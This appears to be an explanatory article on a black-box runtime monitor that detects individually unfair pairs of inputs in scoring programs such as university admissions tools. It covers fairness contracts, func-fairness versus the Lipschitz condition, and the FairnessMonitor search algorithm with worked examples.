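# Checking a deployed program's fairness by searching for unfair input pairs

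## Individual fairness, runtime monitors and the search for counterexamples

A fairness monitor is software that runs beside a decision-making program and looks for people whom that program treats unfairly. The usual example for the monitor described here comes from *Software doping analysis for human oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2024), which imagines a large university that uses a program to score applicants for a PhD in computer science. The program uses the rank of the institution each applicant last graduated from, their grade average and their standardised test result to estimate how well they would do as a student. An employee named Unica rejects everyone whose score falls below a threshold, unless she finds something wrong with the score. Because the university cares about fairness, she has to watch for unfair scores in particular. Checking thousands of files without tools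 is slow, and she will miss some of those scores. The example is meant to show what kind of tool would help her.

A real admissions system inspired the example. In 2013 the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin began to use GRADE, a statistical model that learned from the department's past admissions decisions and gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 5. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) report in *GRADE* that it cut the number of full reviews per applicant by 71 percent and the total reviewing time by at least 74 percent, though a person still looked at every file. The department dropped the system in 2020. In *The Death and Life of an Admissions Algorithm*, published that December, Inside Higher Ed reported that the university gave upkeep as the reason, while critics said the system preserved old biases. One critic, the physicist Steve Rolston, pointed out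 that anyone overseeing such a program has no obvious correct answer to check its decisions about people against, whereas someone can check whether software that sorts pictures of dogs has sorted them correctly.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

Individual fairness requires a program to treat similar people similarly. It partly avoids Rolston's difficulty, because Unica can apply it without knowing what score an applicant deserves. She only needs to find two nearly identical applicants with very different scores. Then either at least one of the scores is wrong, or the comparison left out a good reason for the gap.

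Group fairness, by contrast, compares outcomes across groups, such as the shares of women and men a university admits. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) showed that equal shares can hide blatant unfairness to individuals. For example, a university could admit a tenth of each group but choose carefully in one and draw lots in the other.

GRADE's handling of test results shows how a program might treat near-identical people differently. Waters and Miikkulainen reduced each applicant's result in the quantitative part of the entrance test to whether it was above or below the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles before feeding it into the model. The model therefore received different values for applicants at the 79th and 80th percentiles, but the same values for applicants at the 80th and 89th. This may have been harmless, depending on how heavily the model weighted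 the feature, but an overseer would want to know whether a one-percentile difference ever changed a score by more than it should.

The overseer needs a definition of how much two applicants' scores may differ. Biewer and colleagues put this definition in a fairness contract, which specifies how to measure the distance between two applicants and between two scores, and how far apart the scores may be for each distance between applicants. Everything the monitor reports is relative to that contract. If the contract treats two dissimilar applicants as similar, the monitor will flag a difference in scores that a sensible person would accept.

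### Checking a program while it runs

A runtime monitor checks a system during use against a property specified beforehand. It checks the cases that arise, so it doesn't depend on testers guessing before release which cases will matter. Engineers already use such monitors on unmanned aircraft and computer networks. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built fairness monitors that observe a long sequence of a system's decisions and, after each one, update an estimate of how biased the system has been so far.

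Monitors of that kind only observe the program, but the monitor of Biewer and colleagues also runs it on cases of its own. After the program scores a real applicant, the monitor makes up other applicants, has the program score them too, and compares the scores. The real applicant's data are the actual input, and each made-up applicant is a synthetic input. If the scores of an actual and a synthetic input differ by more than the contract allows, the two inputs form an unfair pair. Unica needs the made-up applicants because the one person whose file would expose an unfair score may not have applied that year.

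The monitor does all this with only black-box access, meaning that it can submit an input and read the output but cannot look inside the program. An outsider often has no more than that. Biewer (2023) notes in the doctoral thesis *Software Doping* that software licences typically forbid users to take the program apart, and a program that has learned its behaviour from data may be hard to understand even for someone who can open it. By contrast, GRADE's developers could see that their model gave weight to only 58 of 427 features, and which ones. Because the monitor needs only black-box access, it works on any kind of scoring program. However, it provides no information about inputs it has not tried or why a score came out as it did. It also needs permission to run the program on invented people, which a vendor might refuse.

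The remaining problem is choosing which people to invent as test inputs. Falsification is a search for an input that breaks a stated property, guided by a number that measures how close each trial came to breaking it. Here that number is the fairness score, which is the distance the contract allows between two outputs minus the distance the monitor observed. A large positive score means the program stayed well within the contract, and a negative score means the pair is unfair.

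A much simpler program, for example, might score applicants from 0 to 100 using only their test result in whole percent. The contract lets the score change by at most 5 for each percentage point of difference in the test result. An applicant with 70 percent on the test has received a score of 60, and the monitor tries three synthetic applicants in turn.

| Synthetic test result | Program's output | Allowed distance | Observed distance | Fairness score |
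|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 78 | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| 69 percent | 58 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 71 percent | 75 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

After two trials, the synthetic applicant whose test result is closer to 70 percent has the lower fairness score, which is some reason for a guided search to keep trying results near 70 percent. The third trial finds an unfair pair, in which one more percentage point on the test would have given the applicant 15 more points.

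### Sound, but not complete

Unica has a decision to make, so the monitor stops at a timeout, which is a limit on the time or on the number of trials. It then reports the smallest fairness score it has seen and the pair that produced it. If the limit in the example had been two trials, the monitor would have reported a smallest score of 3 and would not have found the unfair pair at 71 percent.

A detector is sound if every report of unfairness it makes is correct under the contract. It is complete if it reports unfairness whenever an unfair pair exists. The monitor is sound because it reports unfairness only after comparing both outputs. The two-trial search shows that it is not complete. Biewer and colleagues state both points.

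Soundness alone doesn't make a monitor useful to Unica, since a detector that never reports anything is sound. A detector that flags every applicant is complete, but it is no more useful. The value of a sound monitor depends on how often it finds the unfair pairs that exist. For the one-number program, it could find all of them by trying every result from 0 to 100. This quickly becomes impossible as the program takes in more about each person. GRADE, for example, handled letters of recommendation and several hundred different institutions, so nobody could try every possible application file.

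If the smallest fairness score the search finds is below zero, the search has found a violation, and the monitor can show the unfair pair. If the smallest score is zero or more, the search has found no violation, but an unfair pair may still exist.

Calling the second outcome a "negative result" would be ambiguous. Doctors use the term when a test finds no disease, but here a violation is the case in which the fairness score is negative. If a colleague tells Unica that an applicant's result was negative, she cannot tell whether the monitor found unfairness or failed to find it, and the two call for quite different responses.

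### From printer cartridges to PhD applicants

The monitor draws on two lines of earlier work. The fairness condition goes back to a 2012 conference paper by Dwork and colleagues, which already used university admission as an example. They wanted to build fair classifiers, and they treated the condition as a constraint. Among all classifiers that treat similar people similarly, they looked for the one that minimises the loss to the company using it. They did not trust the company to be fair, and expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would typically supply the measure of similarity. Unica is in a harder position, because somebody else has already built her program and she has to accept whatever it does.

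The technique for checking a finished program comes from research on software doping, in which a manufacturer puts hidden functions into software against the interest of its users or of society. In *Facets of Software Doping*, Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2018) start with printers that refuse another brand's ink cartridge even though it would fit and work. They call this "doping by discrimination" and first define a clean program as one that shows the same visible behaviour with every standard cartridge. A later, looser definition requires that if an input deviates only a reasonable distance from a standard one, the output also deviates by no more than a reasonable distance, where a contract defines "reasonable".

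The printer definition becomes very nearly individual fairness when applicants replace cartridges. Barthe and colleagues had left intention out of it because intention is so hard to settle. That helps here, since a scoring program can be unfair without anyone intending it, and a definition that required intent would not cover such a program. The printer definition also relies on standard cartridges, but it is unclear what a standard applicant would be, so the fairness version compares synthetic inputs with the people who have actually applied.

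*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) turned the informal definitions into mathematical ones and used existing verification techniques to check programs against them. It came out after *Facets of Software Doping* was written but before that paper went online. *On the Detection of Doped Software by Falsification* (Biewer and Hermanns, 2022) combined black-box checks for doping with falsification, using the diesel emissions scandal as the main case. Biewer's thesis, defended in May 2023, takes up fairness monitoring only in its closing chapter, on conclusions and future work.

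The full account followed that August in a preprint by Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), and the journal version appeared in 2024. The full account adds philosophical, psychological and legal assessments to the algorithm, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In April 2024, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) presented the fairness part again in *Taming the AI Monster* at SPIN, a symposium on software model checking. They reasonably describe that paper as "low in genuine originality", but it is the easier place to begin because it puts the fairness monitor first instead of the diesel cars. It also uses the name individual fairness for what the journal article calls func-fairness.

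### How far the monitor has come

Biewer and colleagues write that they have presented the monitor "using a toy example" and do not claim that it is ready for real-life use. In the story of Unica, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants, but these numbers are part of the story and do not come from running the monitor on a university's data. An appendix works through a second invented case, a hiring program that combines five marks for each candidate, and includes a similar warning. They call the question of which fairness contracts would suit a real admissions office "an open research problem".

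They announced plans for an implementation that could work with a real system, and for user studies in which people make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. As of December 2026 no public implementation seems to have appeared, so it is still unclear how often the search finds the unfair pairs in a program of realistic size, and whether someone in Unica's job would decide better with the monitor than without it. The lack of an implementation doesn't affect the monitor's soundness, which follows from how it works.

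Related tools have got further. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) is a public monitoring tool with a graphical display. A user writes a fairness property in a line or two, and the tool plots the relevant rates over time and marks each violation. When applied to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions from December 2025, it showed that software alone handled more than 90 percent of cases in English and Italian throughout the month, while the share for German often fell below 80 percent. However, this measures group fairness, and the tool does not generate hypothetical individuals for comparison.

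Two other projects come closer to Unica's problem. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes working monitors that look for violations of individual fairness among the inputs a black-box program has actually received. *Unbiasing on the Fly* (2024) proposes a framework that searches for counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a person's data. The framework shows a human reviewer any counterfactual it finds beside the original case, with an explanation of how the program reached each judgment.

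## What counts as an unfair pair of inputs

Whether two inputs form an unfair pair depends on the fairness contract. Biewer and colleagues' contract generalises Dwork and colleagues' condition, so it is easier to start with that condition.

### The Lipschitz condition

Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz, after Rudolf Lipschitz, if its output never changes faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Dwork and colleagues applied the idea to programs that draw each person's outcome at random, with probabilities that depend on the person. The probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people. Biewer and colleagues restate this for a program P that always gives the same input the same score. They write dIn for the distance between two inputs, dOut for the distance between two outputs, and L for a fixed number. P is Lipschitz-fair if every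 two inputs i₁ and i₂ satisfy

dOut(P(i₁), P(i₂)) ≤ L · dIn(i₁, i₂).

The contract for the one-number program in the previous section had this form, with L equal to 5, because it allowed scores to differ by up to 5 points for each percentage point of difference on the test. The condition only limits differences, so, as Dwork and colleagues noted, a program that treats everyone identically always satisfies it, even if its scores are useless. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on medical forecasts, says the condition is still a common way to formalise individual fairness.

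Biewer and colleagues find three faults in this kind of contract. One is that the allowed gap between two people's scores grows in proportion to the distance between them. A contract that permits a small jump in the score between close neighbours must therefore also permit a jump ten times as large between people ten times as far apart.

They also object that the condition covers all conceivable inputs. Some of these inputs describe people who could not exist, and unfairness between two such inputs hardly matters in practice. Even when both inputs are realistic, unfairness that might someday affect someone is a threat but not necessarily a harm. Unica needs to know whether the program fairly treats the people who have actually applied.

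Finally, the condition gives a monitor no practical way to check it. The monitor would have to compare each applicant with potentially every other input, and there may be far too many.

### Func-fairness

Biewer and colleagues replace the number L with a function f, and they require one member of every pair to be an actual input. If I is the set of actual inputs, then P is func-fair for I when every i in I and every possible input i′ satisfy

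dOut(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(dIn(i, i′)).

The fairness contract consists of dIn, dOut and f. It leaves out I on purpose, since a contract written with particular applicants in mind could introduce new unfairness.

The Lipschitz condition is the special case of func-fairness in which f(x) = L · x and I contains every possible input. Someone satisfied with a linear f can therefore keep it and still limit the check to real applicants.

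The new definition deals with the first two faults better than with the third. For the one-number program, which accepts whole percentages from 0 to 100, the Lipschitz condition covers 5,050 pairs of different test results, but checking one applicant takes only 100 comparisons. However, i′ still ranges over every possible input, so for larger programs Biewer and colleagues rely on a search with a timeout. The same search would work with a straight-line limit, so monitoring alone is not a reason to give up L.

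Func-fairness is also a weaker guarantee. A program can be func-fair for this year's applicants and still treat next year's unfairly, so the monitor has to check each new applicant.

### John, Synthia and Synclair

A hiring program invented by Biewer and colleagues shows what f can do that L cannot. Other systems give each candidate five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skill. The program P converts each mark into a subscore between 0 and 0.2 and adds up the five subscores. For the first four marks, the subscore rises until the mark reaches 0.8 and then slowly falls, because P treats candidates above that level as overqualified. The skill mark matters less, but the job requires a minimum of skill, so the skill subscore jumps at a mark of roughly 0.19.

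The distance between two candidates is

dIn = √((Δed² + Δex² + Δpe² + Δin² + Δsk²) / 5),

where each Δ is the difference between their marks for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skill. Dividing by 5 keeps the distance between 0 and 1. The distance between two outputs is simply the difference between the two scores, ignoring the sign.

John has a mark of 0.5 in each of the first four categories and 0.2 for skill. Each of the first four marks adds 0.12 to his score and his skill mark adds 0.05, so his score is 4 × 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.53. Synthia is a synthetic candidate with the same marks except for a skill mark of 0.19, just below the jump. Her skill mark adds only 0.02, so her score is 0.50. The input distance between them is √(0.01² / 5), or about 0.0045, and the output distance is 0.03.

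Biewer and colleagues consider a jump of this size normal and therefore fair. To permit it, L must be at least 0.03 divided by the input distance, which they give as 6.7. (The exact figure is 3√5, or about 6.708, so 6.7 lets the pair through only after rounding.)

A second program, P′, differs from P only in its skill subscore, which has a much larger jump at a mark of 0.13. John's skill subscore is now 0.19, and his total score is 0.67. Synclair has the same marks as John except for a skill mark of 0.13, which gives her a skill subscore of 0.01 and a total score of 0.49. The input distance is √(0.07² / 5), or about 0.0313, and the output distance is 0.18. Biewer and colleagues assume that this jump is unfair, because such a small difference in skill should not change the score so much. Yet the pair passes, because L = 6.7 allows an output distance of up to 6.7 × 0.0313, or about 0.21. The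 large jump is spread over a larger input distance, so it amounts to about 5.8 units of output per unit of input, less than the 6.7 for the small jump. Any L low enough to reject Synclair's pair would therefore reject Synthia's too.

The function f that they propose instead uses a different line for each of three ranges of distance:

| Input distance d | Allowed output distance f(d) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.001 + 8d |
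| above 0.01, up to 0.1 | 0.001 + 4d |
| above 0.1, up to 1 | 0.001 + 2d |

The added 0.001 keeps the limit above zero so that the monitor can later divide by it. The pair John and Synthia falls into the first range, and the pair John and Synclair falls into the second.

| Pair | Program | Input distance | Observed output distance | Allowed with L = 6.7 | Allowed by f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Synthia | P | 0.0045 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.037 |
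| John and Synclair | P′ | 0.0313 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.126 |

So f passes the small jump and rejects the large one, as intended.

As an odd side effect, however, the limit drops twice as the distance grows, from 0.081 to 0.041 just beyond 0.01 and from 0.401 to 0.201 at 0.1. A synthetic candidate whose skill mark is 2.2 percentage points from John's may therefore differ from him by 0.080 in score, while one who is 2.3 points away may differ by only 0.042. It would be hard to explain to a candidate why the less similar person has to receive the more similar score. Both verdicts in the example would be the same if the limit stayed at 0.081 until the second line reached that value at a distance of 0.02, and at 0.401 until the third line did so at 0.2. Biewer and colleagues offer their f purely as an illustration and say that a real one should be more sophisticated.

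The verdicts also depend on how sudden the jumps are. Suppose the whole rise of 0.03 in P happened at a skill mark of 0.195. A synthetic candidate just below that mark would be only about 0.0022 away from John, and f would allow a difference of only 0.019, so the monitor could report the jump as unfair even though it was supposed to be fair. Likewise, if the skill subscore in P′ rose by 0.18 over less than 0.06 of a mark, two candidates on either side of the rise would break the Lipschitz condition with L = 6.7. The appendix shows that this L misses the unfairness between John and Synclair, which is what matters to a monitor examining John, but it doesn't show that P′ satisfies the condition for every pair.

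A limit that shrinks almost to zero for near-identical people can never permit a truly sudden jump. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses an approximate version of the Lipschitz condition that adds a small constant to the limit, which seems a simpler remedy. For example, f(d) = 0.03 + 2d allows a difference of 0.039 between John and Synthia and 0.093 between John and Synclair. This gives the intended verdict for both pairs, and the limit never drops as d grows. But the monitor would never report a gap of 0.03 or less, however alike the two people were.

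### Why invent people at all?

Synclair may not exist. If the monitor compared John only with other candidates, it would detect the jump in score only if one of them had a skill mark near 0.13. Some monitors have this limitation because they compare only real inputs. Baum and colleagues argue that Unica is looking for any unfairness of the program towards an applicant, including unfairness that a comparison with the other applicants would not reveal.

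The obvious objection is that some invented candidates are absurd. The hiring program accepts any five marks, including full marks for education and experience with zero for mental ability. The program might score such a candidate strangely, but that would be no reason to doubt John's score. Biewer and colleagues criticised the Lipschitz condition for covering implausible inputs, yet func-fairness still allows them on one side of each pair.

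They reply that comparing an applicant with too many possible people is better than comparing them with too few. The monitor will sometimes flag a case that isn't unfair, but a competent overseer will most likely see that the counterpart is implausible. She can't judge an unfair case that the monitor never flags.

This is convincing for a program with five marks, where Unica can easily see whether the combination makes sense, but less so for one like GRADE, where hundreds of features could make an impossible combination hard to spot. And if the one pair the monitor reports is absurd, Unica may dismiss it and never see a plausible unfair pair with a slightly higher fairness score.

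The contract can help to some extent. Since the hiring scores lie between 0 and 1, the illustrative f no longer restricts the scores of two candidates who are about 0.5 or more apart, and a stricter choice of distances could limit the comparison to more similar candidates. The definitions also permit infinite distances, so whoever writes the contract could put impossible people infinitely far from everyone else and allow any difference in score at that distance. But someone would then have to specify which people are impossible, and mistakenly including real applicants with unusual histories would hide unfairness towards them.

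### Who chooses the distances

The hiring example gives all five marks equal weight in dIn, so a given difference in personality separates two candidates as much as the same difference in education. An employer might not consider the two equally important. *Towards Fair Predictions* gives a medical example, in which a young, obese person and an old, fit one have little in common but may have a similar risk of stroke. People have to decide what similarity means for the task, and their decisions can introduce bias.

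Biewer and colleagues do not recommend a default contract, because the right one depends too much on the program and its use. They hold developers responsible for finding morally acceptable distances, along with those who can make developers choose well, such as government authorities, supervising institutions and certifiers.

These bodies have little law to draw on, at least in the United States. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, report that individual fairness can be traced to the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process, but that no state or federal statute or regulation has turned it into a concrete test. They ran an experiment on which features a similarity measure should include when a program predicts whether a defendant will commit another violent offence. Each of 234 participants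 saw 14 pairs of real defendants with very similar criminal records, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk, and judged whether the difference in labels was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group.

The share of "fair" answers was 54 percent when the measure used the criminal record alone, 56 percent when it added race, 58 percent with age and 54 percent with sex, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that the measure should include age and sex and ignore race, but they base this partly on participants' written reasons and on legal arguments. The 54 percent is perhaps more worrying for anyone writing a contract, because it means that more than half the answers accepted opposite labels for two people whom the measure had picked out as highly similar.

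Other researchers have tried to learn the distance from human judgements. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, argued that the lack of a suitable distance has kept individual fairness out of practical use, and proposed approximating one by questioning a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) expresses more doubt that experts can say how similar two people are. In its method, experts judge only which people are equally deserving. This is easier, but it produces a list of similar pairs instead of a distance. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgements about predictions of reoffending and used them to test several methods of learning a distance. COMPAS is a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending.

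Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, compute a distance between people from answers to questions of the form "is this person more similar to that one or to the other?" The distance can give features different weights and take account of how they combine. The method allows for wrong answers, which it assumes are more common when the two distances being compared are nearly equal. In tests on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit and diabetes, the researchers trained classifiers to be fair under the learned distance. When they used the true distance instead, a measure of the classifiers' fairness changed by less than one percent. However, they had generated the true distance at random and simulated all the answers. The tests show that the method can recover a distance if people have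 a consistent one in mind, but not whether people do.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asked real people both whether two individuals were similar and how large a gap between their scores was acceptable. For each of two groups of defendants in the COMPAS data, African-American and Caucasian, ten annotators judged whether the people in 500 pairs were similar. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah fitted a distance to the majority's answers. Then 30 Black and 30 White respondents each judged, for 200 pairs of defendants who were close under that distance, whether a given gap between the two defendants' risk scores was acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median respondent's limit was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the White panel, though Shah does not consider the difference between the panels established. Both limits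 happen to fall between the jump of 0.03 that Biewer and colleagues call fair and the 0.18 that they call unfair.

These answers fit func-fairness better than they fit the Lipschitz condition. Shah's respondents gave one limit for all pairs that count as similar, and, as Shah points out, making the limit grow in proportion to distance would be an extra assumption. Func-fairness can express their rule with an f that stays at 0.039 for every pair within the similarity threshold and sets no limit beyond it. To learn a limit that varies with distance, researchers would have to ask about pairs at several distances. Shah's rules also compare people only within their own group, so a program could satisfy them while giving everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1.

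Choosing the output distance takes as much care as choosing the input distance. Shah took a trained predictor that broke the elicited limits on 22 percent of the tested pairs and shrank the spread of its scores around one half to a tenth of the original. The violations disappeared, but every decision at a threshold of one half stayed the same. Rescaling P′ in the same way changes John's 0.67 to 0.517 and Synclair's 0.49 to 0.499, a difference of 0.018, which is within the 0.126 that f allows. An employer who rejects everyone below 0.5 would still keep John and reject Synclair.

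This matters to Unica because she also uses a threshold. She could measure the distance between decisions instead of scores, but then two almost identical applicants on either side of the threshold would form an unfair pair, wherever she set it. Dwork and colleagues' condition avoids this by allowing random outcomes, so an applicant's chance of admission can rise gradually with the score, but few universities would want to admit people by lottery.

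## How the monitor searches before the timeout

The monitor of Biewer and colleagues can't compare an applicant with every possible synthetic person, so it selects which ones to try partly at random and partly by how close its earlier trials came to breaking the contract.

### A number to minimise

Func-fairness on its own gives a yes or a no for each pair. If the monitor tried ten synthetic candidates and all ten were within the contract, it would have no reason to try one kind of candidate next rather than another. The fairness score supplies a reason. For an actual input iₐ and a synthetic input iₛ it is

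F(iₐ, iₛ) = f(dIn(iₐ, iₛ)) − dOut(P(iₐ), P(iₛ)),

and an unfair pair is one with F below zero. A search for the smallest F is therefore also a search for an unfair pair.

In the hiring example, John and Synthia have a fairness score of 0.0368 − 0.03, or about 0.0068, under program P. John and Synclair have a score of 0.126 − 0.18, or about −0.054, under P′. John and Synthia are within the contract, but one small change in the skill mark uses up four fifths of the permitted difference, which a yes-or-no answer would not show.

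### The algorithm

Biewer and colleagues call the algorithm FairnessMonitor. When it checks a single applicant, it works as follows:

1. The monitor uses the applicant's own data iₐ as its first synthetic input iₛ. Both distances are zero, so the current score ξ is f(0).
2. It records ξ as the smallest score so far, together with the pair that produced it.
3. A procedure called the proposal scheme takes the current synthetic input and its output, and generates a new synthetic input iₛ′.
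4. The monitor runs P on iₛ′ and computes the new score ξ′.
5. If ξ′ is smaller than the recorded score, the monitor records ξ′ and the new pair instead.
6. It computes α = exp(−β(ξ′ − ξ)), where β is a positive number set in advance, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the random number is no larger than α, the search moves to iₛ′, which becomes the current synthetic input. Otherwise it stays at iₛ.
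7. If time remains, the monitor goes back to step 3. At the timeout it returns the smallest recorded score and its pair.

The monitor updates its record before it decides whether to move. It therefore keeps an unfair pair even if the search doesn't move there, and it doesn't lose the best pair found so far when the search moves to a worse one.

The search continues after it finds a violation because a worse one may exist. An overseer who only wanted to know whether the program had broken the contract could stop at the first score below zero, which proves a violation, and skip the remaining calls. Two runs on the same applicant can return different pairs because the proposals and the decision to move both involve chance.

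### A method from engineering

The search comes from research on physical machines controlled by software. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2010) describes a random walk through a system's possible inputs, steered by a robustness value that measures how far the system's behaviour is from breaking a requirement. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) generalises the method. One example in that paper is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Over 30 seconds, either the car must stay under 120 km/h or the engine must stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The search looks for throttle inputs that make the car exceed both limits.

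In the fairness monitor, synthetic people replace the throttle settings and the fairness score replaces the robustness value. Abbas and colleagues also pointed out that the search can continue after the first violation, and that if it finds none, it can return the behaviour that came closest to a violation.

Biewer and colleagues tried the search on diesel cars, with a timeout of 3,000 trials. Nobody could drive a car through that many tests, so they used recorded trips to predict its nitrogen oxide emissions. For one Audi, they predicted 86 milligrams per kilometre in the standard test, and their contract allowed emissions from similar ways of driving to differ from this by up to 88. The search found a speed profile with predicted emissions of 182, which gives a score of −8. They left testing that profile on a real car for later.

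### Why the search accepts worse scores

If the new score is no higher than the current one, α is at least 1 and the search always moves. If the new score is higher, the chance of moving shrinks as the difference grows, and it shrinks faster with a larger β. For a move under P from John's own data (score 0.001) to Synthia (score 0.0068), the chance is about 0.56 when β is 100 and about 0.003 when β is 1,000.

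A search that accepted only improvements would get stuck at the first candidate whose neighbours all had higher scores, even if there was a violation just beyond them. This is a serious risk for func-fairness because the search usually begins at such a point. It starts by comparing John with himself, and the contract allows almost no difference between the two outputs, so the starting score is close to zero. As the synthetic candidate becomes less like John, the allowed difference grows, and the score rises with it unless the program's output changes just as quickly.

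Suppose P′ gives a skill subscore of 0.19 for every mark from 0.14 to 0.20. If the search lowers John's skill mark and leaves the other four unchanged, the scores are as follows.

| Skill mark of the synthetic candidate | Input distance from John | Allowed output distance | Observed output distance | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (John himself) | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.19 | 0.0045 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |
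| 0.17 | 0.0134 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 0.15 | 0.0224 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.14 | 0.0268 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.108 |
| 0.13 (Synclair) | 0.0313 | 0.126 | 0.18 | −0.054 |

Until the last row, following lower scores leads away from the violation. A search that changed the skill mark by 0.01 at a time and accepted only lower scores would stay at John and report 0.001 however long it ran.

Accepting worse scores helps only if β suits the contract. Abbas and colleagues explain that such a random walk eventually visits low-scoring inputs more often than high-scoring ones. If the proposal scheme is as likely to suggest a step as its reverse, the ratio of visits follows the same exponential as α. With β at 100, a search that changed only the skill mark would in the long run reach a score of 0.14 about once for every 46,000 visits to John's own data. With β at 10, it would reach that score about once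 for every three visits, but the score would have little influence on the walk.

The right β also depends on the scale of the scores. If the program scored candidates from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, and f were scaled to match, every difference between fairness scores would be 100 times as large, and a β of 100 would act as a β of 10,000 does here. Biewer and colleagues do not fix a value for β and allow the monitor to adjust it during the search. They call the technique simulated annealing, which usually starts with a low β so that the search moves freely, then raises β so that the search settles where the scores are lowest.

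### What the proposal scheme decides

The search could have found Synclair in one trial by lowering John's skill mark by 0.07. It would have recorded the pair immediately, without using β. The proposal scheme determines how likely such a trial is, so it may matter more than the rule for accepting moves. Biewer and colleagues specify only that the scheme receives the current synthetic input and its output, and leave the rest to whoever builds the monitor.

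The chance of finding an unfair pair depends heavily on how the monitor changes John's marks. Suppose that P′ also gives a skill subscore of 0.01 for every mark from 0.10 to 0.13, so that any candidate in that range who otherwise matches John forms an unfair pair with him. If every trial starts from John's data and replaces his skill mark with a random number between 0 and 1, each trial has about a 3 percent chance of finding such a candidate, and 200 trials are almost certain to find one. If each trial instead replaces one of the five marks, chosen at random, the chance falls to 0.6 percent per trial and about 70 percent over 200 trials. Replacing all five marks at once would produce a candidate as close to John as these are, within a distance of about 0.045, only about once in 19,000 trials.

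Changing one mark at a time is a limitation when an unfair pair may need changes to two marks. The search can reach such a pair only by first moving to a candidate with one of the changes and then proposing the other. For a program like GRADE, the designer would also have to decide what counts as a small step when the feature is the name of a university.

The monitor can avoid some calls to P because it can compute the distance between two inputs without running P. If the contract allows at least the largest possible output difference at that distance, the pair cannot be unfair. John's score under P′ is 0.67, and no score between 0 and 1 differs from that by more than 0.67. The illustrative f allows at least that much from an input distance of 0.335 onwards, so the monitor could skip all candidates beyond it. In their work on cars, Biewer and colleagues similarly restricted the search beforehand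 to speed profiles within 15 km/h of the standard test. Otherwise, the search would have had to learn to stay in the relevant region before it could look for high emissions. They say such restrictions make the search much more efficient.

### What the overseer receives

FairnessMonitor returns a raw score and two inputs, which an overseer could not easily compare from one applicant to the next. Biewer and colleagues therefore wrap the program and the monitor in a larger one, FairnessAwareSystem. It takes an applicant's data, runs FairnessMonitor for that applicant alone, and returns three things:

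- the program's output for the applicant, which the overseer would have received anyway;
- the normalised score, which is the smallest fairness score divided by the output distance allowed for that pair;
- the synthetic input from that pair, with the program's output for it.

If the search for John under P′ has found Synclair and nothing worse, the wrapper returns John's score of 0.67, a normalised score of −0.054 / 0.126, or about −0.43, and Synclair's five marks with her score of 0.49. A normalised score of −n means that the distance between the two outputs is n + 1 times the contract's limit, so here they are 1.43 times as far apart as the contract allows. The normalised score is at most 1, when the two outputs are identical. If f can be zero, the division may fail, and whoever builds the system has to decide what to return in that case.

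The monitor picks the pair with the lowest raw score and normalises that score only afterwards, but the two scores can rank pairs differently. Under P, comparing John with himself gives a raw score of 0.001 and a normalised score of 1, while comparing him with Synthia gives a raw score of 0.0068 and a normalised score of 0.18. If the search tries Synthia and finds no raw score below 0.001, the wrapper returns a normalised score of 1 and presents John as his own counterpart. It does not report Synthia to the overseer, although she came much closer to the limit in relative terms.

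One remedy would be to minimise the normalised score during the search. It is negative for exactly the same pairs as the unnormalised score, so it would still identify unfair pairs. Every row before Synclair's in the table above would have a normalised score of 1, which would remove the slope that leads the search back to John. The score still wouldn't guide the search towards Synclair.

### The cost of one decision

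Each trial runs the program once, which for most programs will take much longer than computing the distances. If a run takes 50 milliseconds, ten seconds is enough for about 200 trials. Checking all 4,096 applicants in Unica's story would then take about 820,000 runs, or 11.4 hours on one machine. With the 3,000 trials that Biewer and colleagues allowed for cars, each applicant would take two and a half minutes, and all of them about a week.

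The university could shorten this by checking many applicants in parallel, if the vendor permits it and does not charge for each run. Parallel machines help less within one search, because each proposal depends on the result of the previous trial. But the university could run several independent searches for the same applicant at once, and these would be less likely to all get stuck in the same place. Biewer and colleagues ran their search 100 times for a second Audi and found no violation.

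FairnessMonitor can also take a set of actual inputs at once. It then compares each synthetic input with every applicant and keeps the smallest score from any pair. The university already has the program's scores for the 4,096 applicants, so the program has to run only once on each synthetic input, and 200 trials yield more than 800,000 comparisons. Most of these comparisons are between people who have little in common, and the algorithm returns only one pair for the whole set. But a small change would let it keep the smallest score for each applicant. A university could then reuse the synthetic people from one applicant's search to check all the others without running the program again.

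### Does the guidance help?

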